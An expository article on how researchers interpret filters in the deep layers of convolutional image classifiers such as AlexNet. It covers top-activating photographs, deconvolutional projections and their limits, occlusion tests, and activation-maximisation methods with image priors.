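# Interpreting filters in the deep layers of convolutional networks

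## Filters, layers and the question of what a filter detects

A convolutional neural network is a program that assigns an image a label, such as "Egyptian cat" or "computer keyboard", by passing the image through a series of layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic are called weights. A training algorithm starts with random weights and adjusts them gradually, using a large collection of labelled photographs, until the network gets most of the labels right. In many of the layers, the weights form small grids called filters. Engineers choose the number and size of the filters in each layer, but training determines what each filter responds to, and it doesn't produce a description of what that is.

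Researchers have tried to describe what filters detect since around 2012, when these networks became good at recognising objects. They are most interested in the middle and final layers, because some filters there seem to respond to one kind of thing, such as dogs' heads, printed text or human faces. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such a filter represents dogs or faces, and about what evidence could settle the question.

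### One convolution by hand

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, say 0 for black and 10 for white. A filter is a smaller grid. The grids below show a 3×3 filter for vertical edges and two image patches, one that changes from dark to light and one that is light all over.

$$
\text{filter}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}\qquad
\text{edge}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&10\\0&0&10\\0&0&10\end{bmatrix}\qquad
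\text{flat}=\begin{bmatrix}10&10&10\\10&10&10\\10&10&10\end{bmatrix}
$$

The filter's output is the sum of nine products, each a weight multiplied by the pixel beneath it. On the edge patch, the right-hand column contributes three products of 10 and the rest are 0, so the output is 30. On the flat patch, the right-hand column contributes 30 and the left-hand column −30, so the output is 0.

Convolution repeats this sum at every position of the image with the same nine weights. In a 5×5 image where every row is 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, the filter fits in nine positions and gives a 3×3 grid where every row is 30, 30, 0. That grid is the filter's channel, or feature map. Each entry in the grid is a unit, and its value for a given image is its activation.

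Two more operations usually follow. The rectifier replaces every negative number with zero. An edge with the light on the left would give this filter a sum of −30, which the rectifier turns into 0, so the filter responds to edges of one polarity only. Max pooling then slides a small window over the channel and keeps the largest value in each window. A 3×3 window over the grid above keeps a single 30, which shows that there was an edge somewhere in the image but not exactly where. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a standard layer as this same sequence, sometimes with a further step that evens out the responses across channels.

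The next layer takes the channels of the layer below as input, and each of its filters has a weight for every position in each channel it covers. Stacking layers also widens a unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it. A unit in a second layer of 3×3 filters depends on a 3×3 block of first-layer units. The leftmost units in the block depend on pixel columns 1 to 3 and the rightmost on columns 3 to 5, so the block covers five columns and, by the same reasoning, five rows. A third such layer widens the receptive field to 7×7.

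### AlexNet

Most of the older work on deep filters, and much of the newer work, examines AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of a 2012 conference paper, describes the network, which is named after the paper's first author. In a large image recognition contest, a single copy of AlexNet left the correct class out of its top five labels for 18.2% of images, compared with 26.2% for the best rival entry. By 2015, later networks had cut the error by a further factor of three. Researchers still study AlexNet because so many people have already studied its parts.

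AlexNet has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) and three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8), in which each unit has its own weight for every value in the layer below. Max pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5. The receptive fields in the table come from *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014), which used a near-copy of AlexNet and 227×227-pixel images.

| Layer | Weights per filter | Channels | Positions per channel | Receptive field (pixels) |
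|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11×11×3 | 96 | 55×55 | 11×11 |
| conv2 | 5×5×48 | 256 | 27×27 | 51×51 |
| conv3 | 3×3×256 | 384 | 13×13 | 99×99 |
| conv4 | 3×3×192 | 384 | 13×13 | 131×131 |
| conv5 | 3×3×192 | 256 | 13×13 | 163×163 |
| fc6, fc7 | – | 4,096 units each | – | whole image |
| fc8 | – | 1,000 units, one per class | – | whole image |

(The depths of 48 and 192 are half of what one would expect, because Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network between two graphics cards and let some layers read only the channels on their own card.)

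Conv5 has 256 filters, 256 channels and 256×13×13 = 43,264 units. Papers often use these terms loosely. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) counts 256 "units" in conv5, meaning whole channels. A channel can respond to a face anywhere in the picture, while a single unit can respond only to a face in its own receptive field.

Receptive fields grow by much more than two pixels per layer because the early layers skip positions. Conv1 moves its filters four pixels at a time, and two rounds of pooling each double that step, so from conv3 on, neighbouring units in a channel are 16 pixels apart in the image. Each 3×3 filter reaches one step further on either side and so adds 32 pixels to the width of the receptive field, which grows from 67 pixels after the second pooling to 99 in conv3, 131 in conv4 and 163 in conv5. By this count, a conv5 unit near the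 centre can respond to about half the area of the image.

In practice, a deep filter draws on much less of the image than its theoretical receptive field. Zhou and colleagues masked 11×11-pixel patches of a photograph at about 5,000 positions in turn and recorded how far a channel's activation changed. They averaged the results over the photographs that activated the channel most. After the last pooling step, where the theoretical receptive field is 195 pixels wide, the region that affected the activation was about 70 pixels wide. This figure is rough because such small patches could miss an influence spread thinly over the image, but the mathematical analysis in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) also found that influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field, roughly as a bell curve. A deep filter in AlexNet responds mainly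 to a region under a third of the picture's width, which is large enough for a head or a wheel but seldom for a scene.

### Faces without a face class

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million images in roughly 22,000 categories. The contest used a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. In this literature, "trained on ImageNet" nearly always means trained on that subset.

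None of the 1,000 classes is "face". *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) lists only three that are kinds of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The study combined an automatic detector with paid annotators to find every face in the subset, and counted 562,626 faces in 17% of the images. Faces appear in 97.5% of the bridegroom photographs but 0.1% of those of the rock beauty, a saltwater fish, and in 59% of the images across the clothing classes but under 2% across the birds. A face in the picture therefore changes the odds between classes considerably. A filter that responded to faces could help the network choose the right label even though no label mentions them, which is why faces became a favourite test case.

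### What training fixes and what it leaves open

Training raises the average probability that the network gives to the correct class across the training images. This objective applies directly to each unit in the last layer, fc8. The tiger shark unit, for example, must have a high value for images of tiger sharks and a lower value than the correct class's unit for other images, and each failure increases the loss. Finding class-selective units in fc8 would therefore not be a discovery, since the training objective requires them.

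The layers in between have no such target. The textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* gives this as the reason they are called hidden layers. The training data specify only the final output, and the learning algorithm must find a way to use the other layers to produce it. This doesn't require hidden units that each respond to a single class. Suppose a network must tell dogs, cars and boats apart and has two hidden units. Unit A has activation 1 for dogs and cars and 0 for boats, while unit B has activation 1 for dogs and boats and 0 for cars. If the dog output is A + B − 1, the car output A − B and the boat output B − A, the correct output is the highest for every image, even though each hidden unit responds to two classes.

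Hidden units could also be class-selective in principle, but studies disagree about whether any are. Zhou and colleagues reported many object detectors in hidden layers, including in a network trained only to classify scenes. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied stricter measures and concluded that there are none.

### Why deep weights make no picture

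The weights of a conv1 filter show what it detects. Each filter has one weight for every red, green and blue value in an 11×11 patch, so the weights form a small colour picture, and the patches that excite the filter most are those that resemble that picture. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 filters, which show stripes of various widths and angles, and blobs of colour.

A conv5 filter has 3×3×192 weights, each of which multiplies the activation of a conv4 channel. The weights show, for example, how heavily the filter weights channel 57 in its upper left corner. This is informative only if we know what channel 57 responds to, which depends on conv3, and so on through the earlier layers.

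If the layers only multiplied and added, they would collapse into one linear step, and researchers could multiply the weights through and print a 163×163 picture for each filter. The rectifiers and the pooling prevent this because they set some activations to zero and discard others, depending on the photograph. The same pixel can raise a unit's activation in one image and make no difference in the next, so no single picture can summarise the filter. Researchers therefore study deep filters through their behaviour. They record activations over many photographs, synthesise images that produce high activations, or disable the filter and observe what goes wrong.

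### From edges to objects

In the common account, the first layer responds to edges and colours, the next few to textures, later ones to parts of objects, and the last convolutional layers to whole objects, which the fully connected layers then combine into classes. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives roughly this account.

The idea that deeper filters detect more complex, nameable things is better treated as two hypotheses. The first is that the patterns that excite a filter become more complex with depth. The second is that each filter corresponds to one thing with a name. *Learned Features* describes the alternative to the second, complete entanglement, in which no channel is specific to dog snouts and all the channels contribute to recognising them. The first hypothesis could still be true of an entangled network.

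Decent evidence supports the idea that filters in deeper layers detect more complex features. Zeiler and Fergus randomly selected channels from a network much like AlexNet and identified the image structures that caused each channel's nine strongest activations. In layer 2 these were corners and places where edges and colours meet; in layer 3, meshes and printed text; in layer 4, dogs' faces and birds' legs; and in layer 5, keyboards and whole dogs in varied poses. Zhou and colleagues asked online workers to name the common theme in the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each channel and to place it in one of six groups, from simple colours to scenes. Simple elements were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes were more common in the late ones.

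The same data give much weaker support to the idea that each filter detects one nameable thing. Zhou and colleagues included a channel in this breakdown only if more than 75% of its regions fitted the name the worker had given. About 60% of the channels in each layer passed, so the rest had no theme clear enough to count. Both studies also looked only at the strongest responses, so they don't show what else activates the same channel slightly less strongly.

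### Three claims about a "face filter"

When people call something a face filter they may mean any of these:

- the filter responds to faces;
- it responds only to faces;
- the network uses it, to recognise faces or whatever else a face gives a clue to.

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) give examples of filters that respond to one kind of object but not only to that kind. They built a program that displays every channel of an AlexNet-type network live while someone moves about in front of a webcam. Channel 151 of conv5 responded to faces across changes of size, pose and lighting. The nine training images that excited it most all showed human faces, but it also responded to a cat's face and a lion's, so it doesn't respond only to human faces, though it may respond only to faces. Channel 2 of the same layer seemed to be a filter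 for dogs' faces, judging by its nine top images, until flowers on a blanket excited it too. One such exception is enough to refute the claim that a filter responds only to one thing, but establishing that claim requires a survey of everything else the network might meet, including images that excite the filter moderately.

Yosinski and colleagues wrote that the network learns to identify faces and text because they are helpful partial information for the later decision. This is plausible because faces are spread unevenly over the ImageNet classes, but the researchers did not test it, and a channel's strong response to a feature is poor evidence that the network uses that feature to classify the image. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and tracked the most active channel in layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. In one photograph, the channel responded to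 faces, while the probability depended on a dog elsewhere in the picture. In another, the channel responded to lettering on a car, while the classification depended mostly on the wheel.

Yang and colleagues trained several kinds of network on images with every face blurred and evaluated them on images blurred in the same way. The share of images with the right class among the top five labels fell by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and by 0.7 when they covered the faces completely. The result shows that networks can learn the task without clear faces, since they could pick up other cues during training. A network trained on clear faces may still rely on its channel 151, and finding out requires changing that channel's activation and checking which answers change.

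## Looking at the photographs that excite a filter most

The simplest way to study a deep filter is to collect the photographs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. The usual procedure is:

1. Run every image in a dataset through the trained network.
2. For each image, record the channel's highest activation and the position where it occurred. A conv5 channel in AlexNet has 13×13 = 169 positions, so this step keeps one value in 169.
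3. Rank the images by this value and keep the top few, often nine.
4. Crop each image to the receptive field of the unit at the recorded position.

Someone then looks at the crops and names what they share. The cropping in step 4 matters because only the part of the image inside the receptive field can affect the unit. Without it, a viewer might attribute the activation to a wedding dress when it came from the church window behind it.

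A conv5 crop can be 163 pixels wide, which is enough to include a dog, a ball and a lawn. Zeiler and Fergus therefore also used a deconvolutional network to find which part of the crop caused the activation.

### Projecting an activation back to pixels

A deconvolutional network runs the original network's operations in reverse, from one chosen activation down to the pixels. Zeiler and Fergus first passed a photograph through the network in the normal direction. They then set every other activation in the chosen layer to zero and applied up to three operations for each layer on the way down:

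- Unpooling undoes max pooling approximately. During the forward pass, the program notes which position in each pooling window held the largest value. These notes are called switches. If a window held 3, 8, 1 and 0, the backward pass puts the 8 back in its old position and fills the other three with zeros. Layers without pooling skip this operation.
- Rectifying replaces negative values with zero, because the activations in the forward network are never negative.
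- Filtering stamps a copy of the filter onto the layer below for each remaining value, multiplied by that value, and adds up the copies where they overlap. With the vertical-edge filter shown earlier, a value of 8 produces a column of −8s, a column of 0s and a column of 8s, which is a small picture of an edge from dark to light.

The result looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which some structures stand out and others have faded.

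Zeiler and Fergus made these projections for the nine strongest activations of randomly chosen channels and printed them beside the crops. For one channel in layer 5, the nine crops seemed to have little in common, but the projections all showed the grass in the background. The projections for a channel generally resembled each other more than the crops did, and they exaggerated details such as dogs' eyes and noses. In deeper layers, the subjects were more complex and the nine examples for each channel were more varied. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the features were far from random, and that deeper ones tolerate more variation and separate the classes better.

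Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve on AlexNet. Projections from AlexNet's second layer contained artefacts, which they traced to the first layer's four-pixel steps. They built a network with two-pixel steps and smaller first-layer filters. It left the correct class out of its top five labels for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet.

### Covering parts of the photograph

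Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections with the grey-square experiment from the previous section, known as an occlusion test. If a projection is right, the channel's activation should fall when the square covers the region the projection shows.

One of the three printed photographs showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the channel's activation and the probability of "pomeranian" both fell, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". In the other two, the photographs of faces and car lettering described earlier, the channel and the classification depended on different regions.

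The occlusion test gives better evidence of a cause than a projection does, because it changes the image and measures the effect. But it only shows where the cause is. If a channel's activation falls when the square covers a dog's face, the channel could have been responding to the eyes, the fur or the round outline. The square also adds edges that the photograph did not have, which could account for some of the change.

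### What the projections depend on

In *Salient deconvolutional networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) later found a serious problem with the deconvolutional network. They passed a photograph through AlexNet, kept the switches, and ran the backward pass separately from the most active unit, a random unit, and a random mixture of all the units in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started deep in the network. The switches come from the photograph, so they carry much of its structure into the projection whichever unit is chosen.

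Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why this happens even in a network that has learned nothing. Take an image patch *y* and a filter *w* whose weights are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*. Count the filter only if its response to the patch is positive. The average over many such filters is

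$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\,w\cdot\mathbf{1}(w^{\top}y>0)\,\right]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}
$$

where **1**(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the patch itself, rescaled. Each filter that responds positively resembles the patch slightly, by chance, and adding up hundreds of them cancels the differences and leaves the patch. Max pooling mostly selects positive responses, and the rectifying step on the way back ensures that the filters are added rather than subtracted. Together they redraw the photograph.

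The experiments supported this analysis. When VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, had random weights, the projection reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat in fine detail. When VGG-16 was trained, some patches disappeared from the projection, but the choice of class hardly affected which ones. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat, but the projection stayed almost the same.

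These experiments started from class units in the last layer, so they provide less evidence about channels in conv5, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same weakness at the last pooling layer. They could not obtain the network that Zeiler and Fergus used, and their projections were less sharp than the published ones, so the originals may have been somewhat more informative. Still, a projection is weak evidence about a particular filter. Testing the grass example would require a separate experiment, such as covering the grass and measuring the channel again. The criticism does not affect the ranked photographs, since finding them requires only the forward pass.

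### Why the top nine can miss the flowers

The ranked photographs can also miss some of the things that excite a channel. Flowers excited the dog-face channel of Yosinski and colleagues, for example, but none appeared in its nine top images. The projections of those images did not show any flowers either, because a projection can only pick out parts of the photographs already selected.

Suppose that a channel's activation reaches 100 for the best dog faces and 80 for the best flowers. ImageNet has many classes of dog, so far more than nine dog photographs will have activations above 80, and dogs will fill all nine places in the ranking. The best flower could still excite the channel more than most dogs do. Those nine images are fewer than one in 100,000 of the training set.

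Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect on the network comes from its top images. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They set one channel at a time to zero and computed its impact *I* on each image, which combines the change in accuracy with the change in the loss. With the images ranked from the strongest activation to the weakest, the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction β of the *N* images is

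$$
TI(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N}|I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|I(x_{(i)})|}
$$

If every image mattered equally, this share would equal β. The table gives the average over channels.

| Images included | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| top 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| top 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 39.4% |
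| top 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 15 images matters nearly nine times as much as an average one, but they are so few that together they account for almost none of the total. The measure probably somewhat understates their importance. It adds up absolute values, so a channel that determined the label of a few photographs and slightly shifted the loss on thousands of others would also get a low share for its top images. Even so, a description that fits only those 15 images leaves out most of what the channel does.

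### Dependence on the dataset

A channel's top images also depend on which photographs the dataset contains. If two things usually appear together, the photographs can't show which of them the channel responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives examples from GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network. The top photographs for one channel showed baseballs, but the channel may have been responding to stripes. Those for another showed animals' faces, but that channel may have been responding only to the snouts. The article uses synthetic images to distinguish between these possibilities.

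Other causes never appear in the ranking because the dataset doesn't include them. Yosinski and colleagues noted that the 1,000 ImageNet classes leave out most common household objects, so a channel could respond strongly to one of these without anyone noticing. *What is Missing?* (2026) is about units that respond when something is absent. An absence is hard to find by looking for an object that all the top photographs contain.

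### Looking beyond the top images

One remedy is to look at photographs from the whole range of a channel's activations. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to the maximum into eight equal bands and plotted which classes appeared in each. Channel 136 in the last group of layers responded to snow and skiing in the upper bands and to dog-like animals in the lower ones. Descriptions based on the top images left out the animals. Channel 140 responded to birds across the whole range, but the kinds of bird differed between bands.

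A wider sample of photographs can also support the original interpretation of a filter. *Curve Detectors* (2020) examined filters in InceptionV1 that seem to respond to curved lines, and classified photographs that activated them to different degrees. The weaker responses came from edges and angles, which resemble curves, so the article concluded that any unrelated second function must be rare.

Sampling images by rank rather than by activation can make a channel look less selective than it is. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes a method for labelling channels automatically, found that its labels fitted the top 0.1% of images well, while random samples from the top 1% and 5% often showed other things. Even a perfect detector for a single class could produce this result, because the ImageNet validation set has only about 50 images per class, or 0.1% of the total. The rest of the detector's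 top 1% would have to show something else. The paper notes that the shortage of images makes the result unsurprising. Telling a selective channel from an unselective one requires the activations as well as the ranks, because a perfect detector's activation would drop sharply after the fiftieth image.

*LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (Guo and Farrell, 2025) shows a column of images for each of many final-layer filters, sampled at even intervals of rank from the strongest activation to the weakest. The pattern was clearest at the top and faded further down, and many filters responded to several patterns. Guo and Farrell interpret a higher activation as greater confidence that a pattern is present. That may often be right, but it doesn't fit channel 136, whose moderate activations came from dogs rather than from doubtful cases of snow.

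A description of the whole range needs more than one concept. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the range into bands and describes each separately. Oikarinen and Weng considered the result hard to read, since it can involve 15 concepts per channel, and used a weighted sum instead. For channel 136, the sum begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each name stands for the probability that the image contains that thing. They tested such sums by predicting activations on 10,000 images not used to fit the weights. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, which fits its labels to the top 100 images. The sums are a clear improvement but still describe a typical channel poorly, since a correlation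 of 0.38 accounts for only about a seventh of the variation.

Live input allows tests beyond the images in the dataset. With the webcam program that Yosinski and colleagues built, a user can hold up an object, turn it, cover half of it and watch the channel respond. The user can easily test a guess about a filter this way, even with objects that no ImageNet class covers, but will find only the exceptions to the guess that they think to try or happen to have in the room.

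### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still rely heavily on top images, including studies of newer kinds of network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches and process them together. It used sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations with a few features from a large learned set, and labelled 6,600 of the features by hand. It found the features easier to interpret when the display included the most activating patch and class as well as the most activating image. Features in early layers seemed meaningless in whole images but made sense in individual patches. One responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lay within a single patch.

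*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), which covers AlexNet and two later convolutional networks, describes units by their top 0.5% of activations and uses a broader range only as a check. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies networks that process both pictures and text. It compares descriptions based on five of a unit's top 20 examples with those based on five random examples, scoring each by how well it predicts activations. For visual units, descriptions from top examples scored 0.160 and those from random examples scored 0.140. However, the test used five other examples from the same top 20, so a description could miss what the unit does at lower activations without losing any score.

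Other studies look beyond the images that excite a unit most. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), paid online workers judged five methods of describing units, and the weighted sums of Oikarinen and Weng did best by a clear margin. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to propose and refine descriptions, first records a unit's activations on 50 images from each of 1,000 classes. It then scores every class, including those that excite the unit only moderately and would never reach its top nine.

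## Synthesising an image that excites a filter

Ranked photographs can reveal only causes that the dataset contains. Activation maximisation builds an image instead. A program starts from random noise or plain grey, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen activation, and adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that activation. It repeats this for hundreds or thousands of steps while the network's weights stay fixed. The resulting image is called a feature visualisation.

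Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and defined its goal as

$$
x^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} a(x)
$$

where *a*(*x*) is the activation for image *x*, and the norm ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Without the fixed norm ρ, the program could raise many activations indefinitely just by increasing the contrast. Erhan and colleagues set ρ to the average norm of the images in the dataset.

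Their networks were small, had no convolutional layers and learned without labels, from 28×28-pixel handwritten digits or 12×12-pixel patches of photographs. They ran the program from nine random starting images per unit, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the mathematics doesn't guarantee a single best pattern. With 20×20 patches, the runs ended in different patterns. Erhan and colleagues doubted that a deep unit would have any simple picture for larger images.

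Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a network much like AlexNet. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty, maximising *S*(*x*) − λ‖*x*‖², where *S* is the last layer's score for a class and λ sets the penalty's strength. The images were faint but partly recognisable, and each mixed several aspects of the class.

### A linear unit and a deep one

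The gradient lists, for every pixel, how fast the activation rises as the pixel's value increases. For a linear unit with weights *w*, the activation is the sum of the products of weights and pixels, so the gradient is *w* whatever the image. Suppose the program adds η times the gradient at each step and then shrinks the whole image by a fraction θ to limit its contrast:

$$
x\leftarrow(1-\theta)(x+\eta w)
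$$

With θ = 0.1, η = 1 and a blank starting image, *x* is 0.9*w* after one step, 1.71*w* after two and 2.44*w* after three. The growth slows down because each step removes a tenth of a larger image. It stops when the step leaves *x* unchanged:

$$
x=(1-\theta)(x+\eta w)\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,\eta w=9w
$$

For the vertical-edge filter in the first section, this image has a column of −9s, a column of 0s and a column of 9s, which is the filter itself with more contrast. (Pixel values can be negative because programs usually subtract the training-set average from them.) The other constraints also produce scaled copies of the filter, ρ*w*/‖*w*‖ for a fixed norm and *w*/(2λ) for the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues.

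A deep unit has no such simple answer because its gradient changes with the image. Take a pooling unit that keeps the larger of two responses, one from a vertical-edge filter *w*₁ and one from a horizontal-edge filter *w*₂. Only the larger response affects the activation, so the gradient is either *w*₁ or *w*₂. If the random starting image resembles a vertical edge slightly more, every step strengthens that edge and the program ends at 9*w*₁. The unit would respond just as strongly to 9*w*₂, but the program never reaches that image from this start. A conv5 unit depends on thousands of such comparisons, and the program can only reach an image that no small change improves.

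The program finds the gradient with a backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this pass handles convolution and pooling exactly as the deconvolutional projection described earlier does, and differs only at the rectifier. The backward pass keeps the gradient wherever the rectifier's forward input was positive, while the deconvolutional network keeps the values that are positive on the way back.

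### Choosing what to maximise

Optimising an image for a single conv5 unit in AlexNet changes only the pixels in that unit's 163×163 receptive field, since the gradient is zero everywhere else. When the target is a whole channel, the objective includes all 169 positions, and copies of the preferred pattern tend to spread across the image. *Feature Visualization* used whole channels for most of its images.

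For a class there is a further choice. The last layer gives each class *c* a score *S*<sub>c</sub>, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$
P_c=\frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}
$$

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's score rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. If two classes score 5 and 3, the first has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the second score to 1 raises that probability to 0.98, although the image may contain no more of the first class than before. They also tried maximising the probability, but the results were less clear.

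The explanation may be more mundane. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the method, compared the gradients of the alternatives. The gradient of the probability is

$$
\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x}=P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_j P_j\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial x}\right)
$$

If 1,000 classes start out equally likely, the factor *P*<sub>c</sub> is 0.001 and the image hardly changes. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor, and the survey reports that it works well. It also has an advantage over maximising the raw score, because an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" also strongly excites the unit for "impala", a similar antelope, and so may not show what distinguishes the two.

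### Why the basic method produces noise

Unconstrained activation maximisation on a modern network trained on photographs produces images that look like coloured static. The survey gives an example for the "bell pepper" unit of an AlexNet-type network. The network classified the image as a bell pepper, though no person would recognise it as one. Such images consist largely of high frequencies, which are patterns that change from one pixel to the next.

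One reason is the number of pixels. A 227×227 colour image contains 154,587 values, and changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the activation if they all push it the same way. This doesn't explain why high frequencies dominate. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested that the cause is in the first layer. Photographs contain more energy at low frequencies, and in their measurements the five conv1 edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. For both groups to influence conv2 equally, the weights on the second group would need to be about 17 times larger. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would amplify high frequencies by the same factor. *Feature Visualization* points to another source, the checkerboard pattern left in the gradient by each pooling step and each convolution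 that skips positions.

The noise excites the unit, but nothing like it occurs in photographs, and it doesn't show what makes the unit respond to them. Researchers therefore add an image prior, a constraint that keeps the synthetic image similar to a photograph.

### Decay, blur and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues alternated each gradient step with an operation *r* that makes the image slightly more regular:

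$$
x\leftarrow r\!\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)
$$

The linear example above is the case where *r* only shrinks the image. They used four operations, each with its own side effect.

| Operation | What it corrects | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Decay: multiply every pixel by 1 − θ | a few extreme pixels that dominate the image | lower contrast |
| Blur: average each pixel with its neighbours | high-frequency noise | loss of real edges and fine texture |
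| Clip by size: set the faintest pixels to zero | faint patterns all over the background | a blank background, even if it had some effect |
| Clip by contribution: set to zero the pixels that affect the activation least | the same faint patterns | sparse outlines |

Measuring each pixel's contribution directly would take a separate forward pass for each of 51,529 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues instead estimated each contribution by multiplying the pixel's three colour values by their gradients and adding the products.

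To set the strengths, Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of settings and kept four combinations that complemented each other. Their favourite used very weak decay and a blur every fourth step, with no clipping. Another cleared the faintest half of the pixels, and another cleared the 90% that contributed least. The empty backgrounds in pictures made with clipping therefore come partly from the settings. They wrote that a viewer could guess the class from the images in nearly every case, but this was their own impression.

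The synthetic images for channel 2 of conv5, the dog-face channel, contained traces of flowers, which the top photographs had not revealed.

### Waves instead of pixels, and random shifts

*Feature Visualization* (2017) addressed the noise by having the program adjust the coefficients of the image's Fourier transform rather than its pixels. The transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a frequency, a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its light and dark bands fall). The program scales the coefficients so that all frequencies start with equal energy.

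If the coefficient of a wave in the image is *sz*, where *s* is a fixed scale and *z* is the number that the program adjusts, then the gradient with respect to *z* is *s* times the gradient with respect to the coefficient. A change in *z* also changes the coefficient by *s* times as much, so a plain gradient step changes the coefficient *s*² times as much as it would if the program adjusted the coefficient directly. If *s* is inversely proportional to frequency, the coefficient of a wave with ten times the frequency changes a hundredth as much per step for the same gradient with respect to the coefficient.

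This changes which maximum the program reaches first. The maxima themselves stay the same, and any image is still reachable, including those with high frequencies. The article does not settle whether the change only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint, but it still reduced the noise when every other constraint was switched off. The program treats colours similarly, adjusting combinations that vary independently in photographs instead of red, green and blue.

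The article's other method was to transform the image at random before every step. The program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8. The image has to keep the activation high under all these changes. Stripes one pixel wide fail, because a shift of one pixel swaps the dark stripes with the light ones, while a shape 40 pixels wide is barely affected. As a side effect, the method hides any real dependence a unit has on fine detail in an exact position.

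### Letting another network draw the image

All these priors control local properties such as smoothness and contrast, so they don't stop a picture of a bell pepper from consisting of scattered fragments of pepper. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) used a generator, a second network trained on ImageNet photographs to produce images.

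The generator's input is a code of 4,096 numbers, the fc6 activations of an AlexNet-type network, and its output is an image. Its training had three objectives: the image should match the photograph that produced the code, it should produce similar activations, and it should fool a third network trained to tell synthetic images from real ones. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw an image from the current code.
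2. Pass the image through the network under study and read the target activation.
3. Send the gradient back through that network and through the generator to the code.
4. Adjust the code, penalise its norm slightly, and keep each of its numbers within a range based on codes from real photographs.

The weights of both networks stay fixed. Since the search covers only images the generator can produce, colours look natural and most objects are whole. Codes from convolutional layers worked less well and gave repeated fragments, possibly because each number in such a code represents only a small area and nothing coordinates the areas.

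For hidden units in a scene-recognition network, the images suggested much the same themes as the names people had given to the image regions that activated each unit most strongly. Occasionally they revealed more, such as that a unit for television screens also responded to people on television. But the generator produced bad human and animal faces when the target was a hidden unit, so it is a poor tool for studying face filters. The images were also worse when the network under study, such as GoogLeNet or ResNet-50, was not the one that had supplied the codes.

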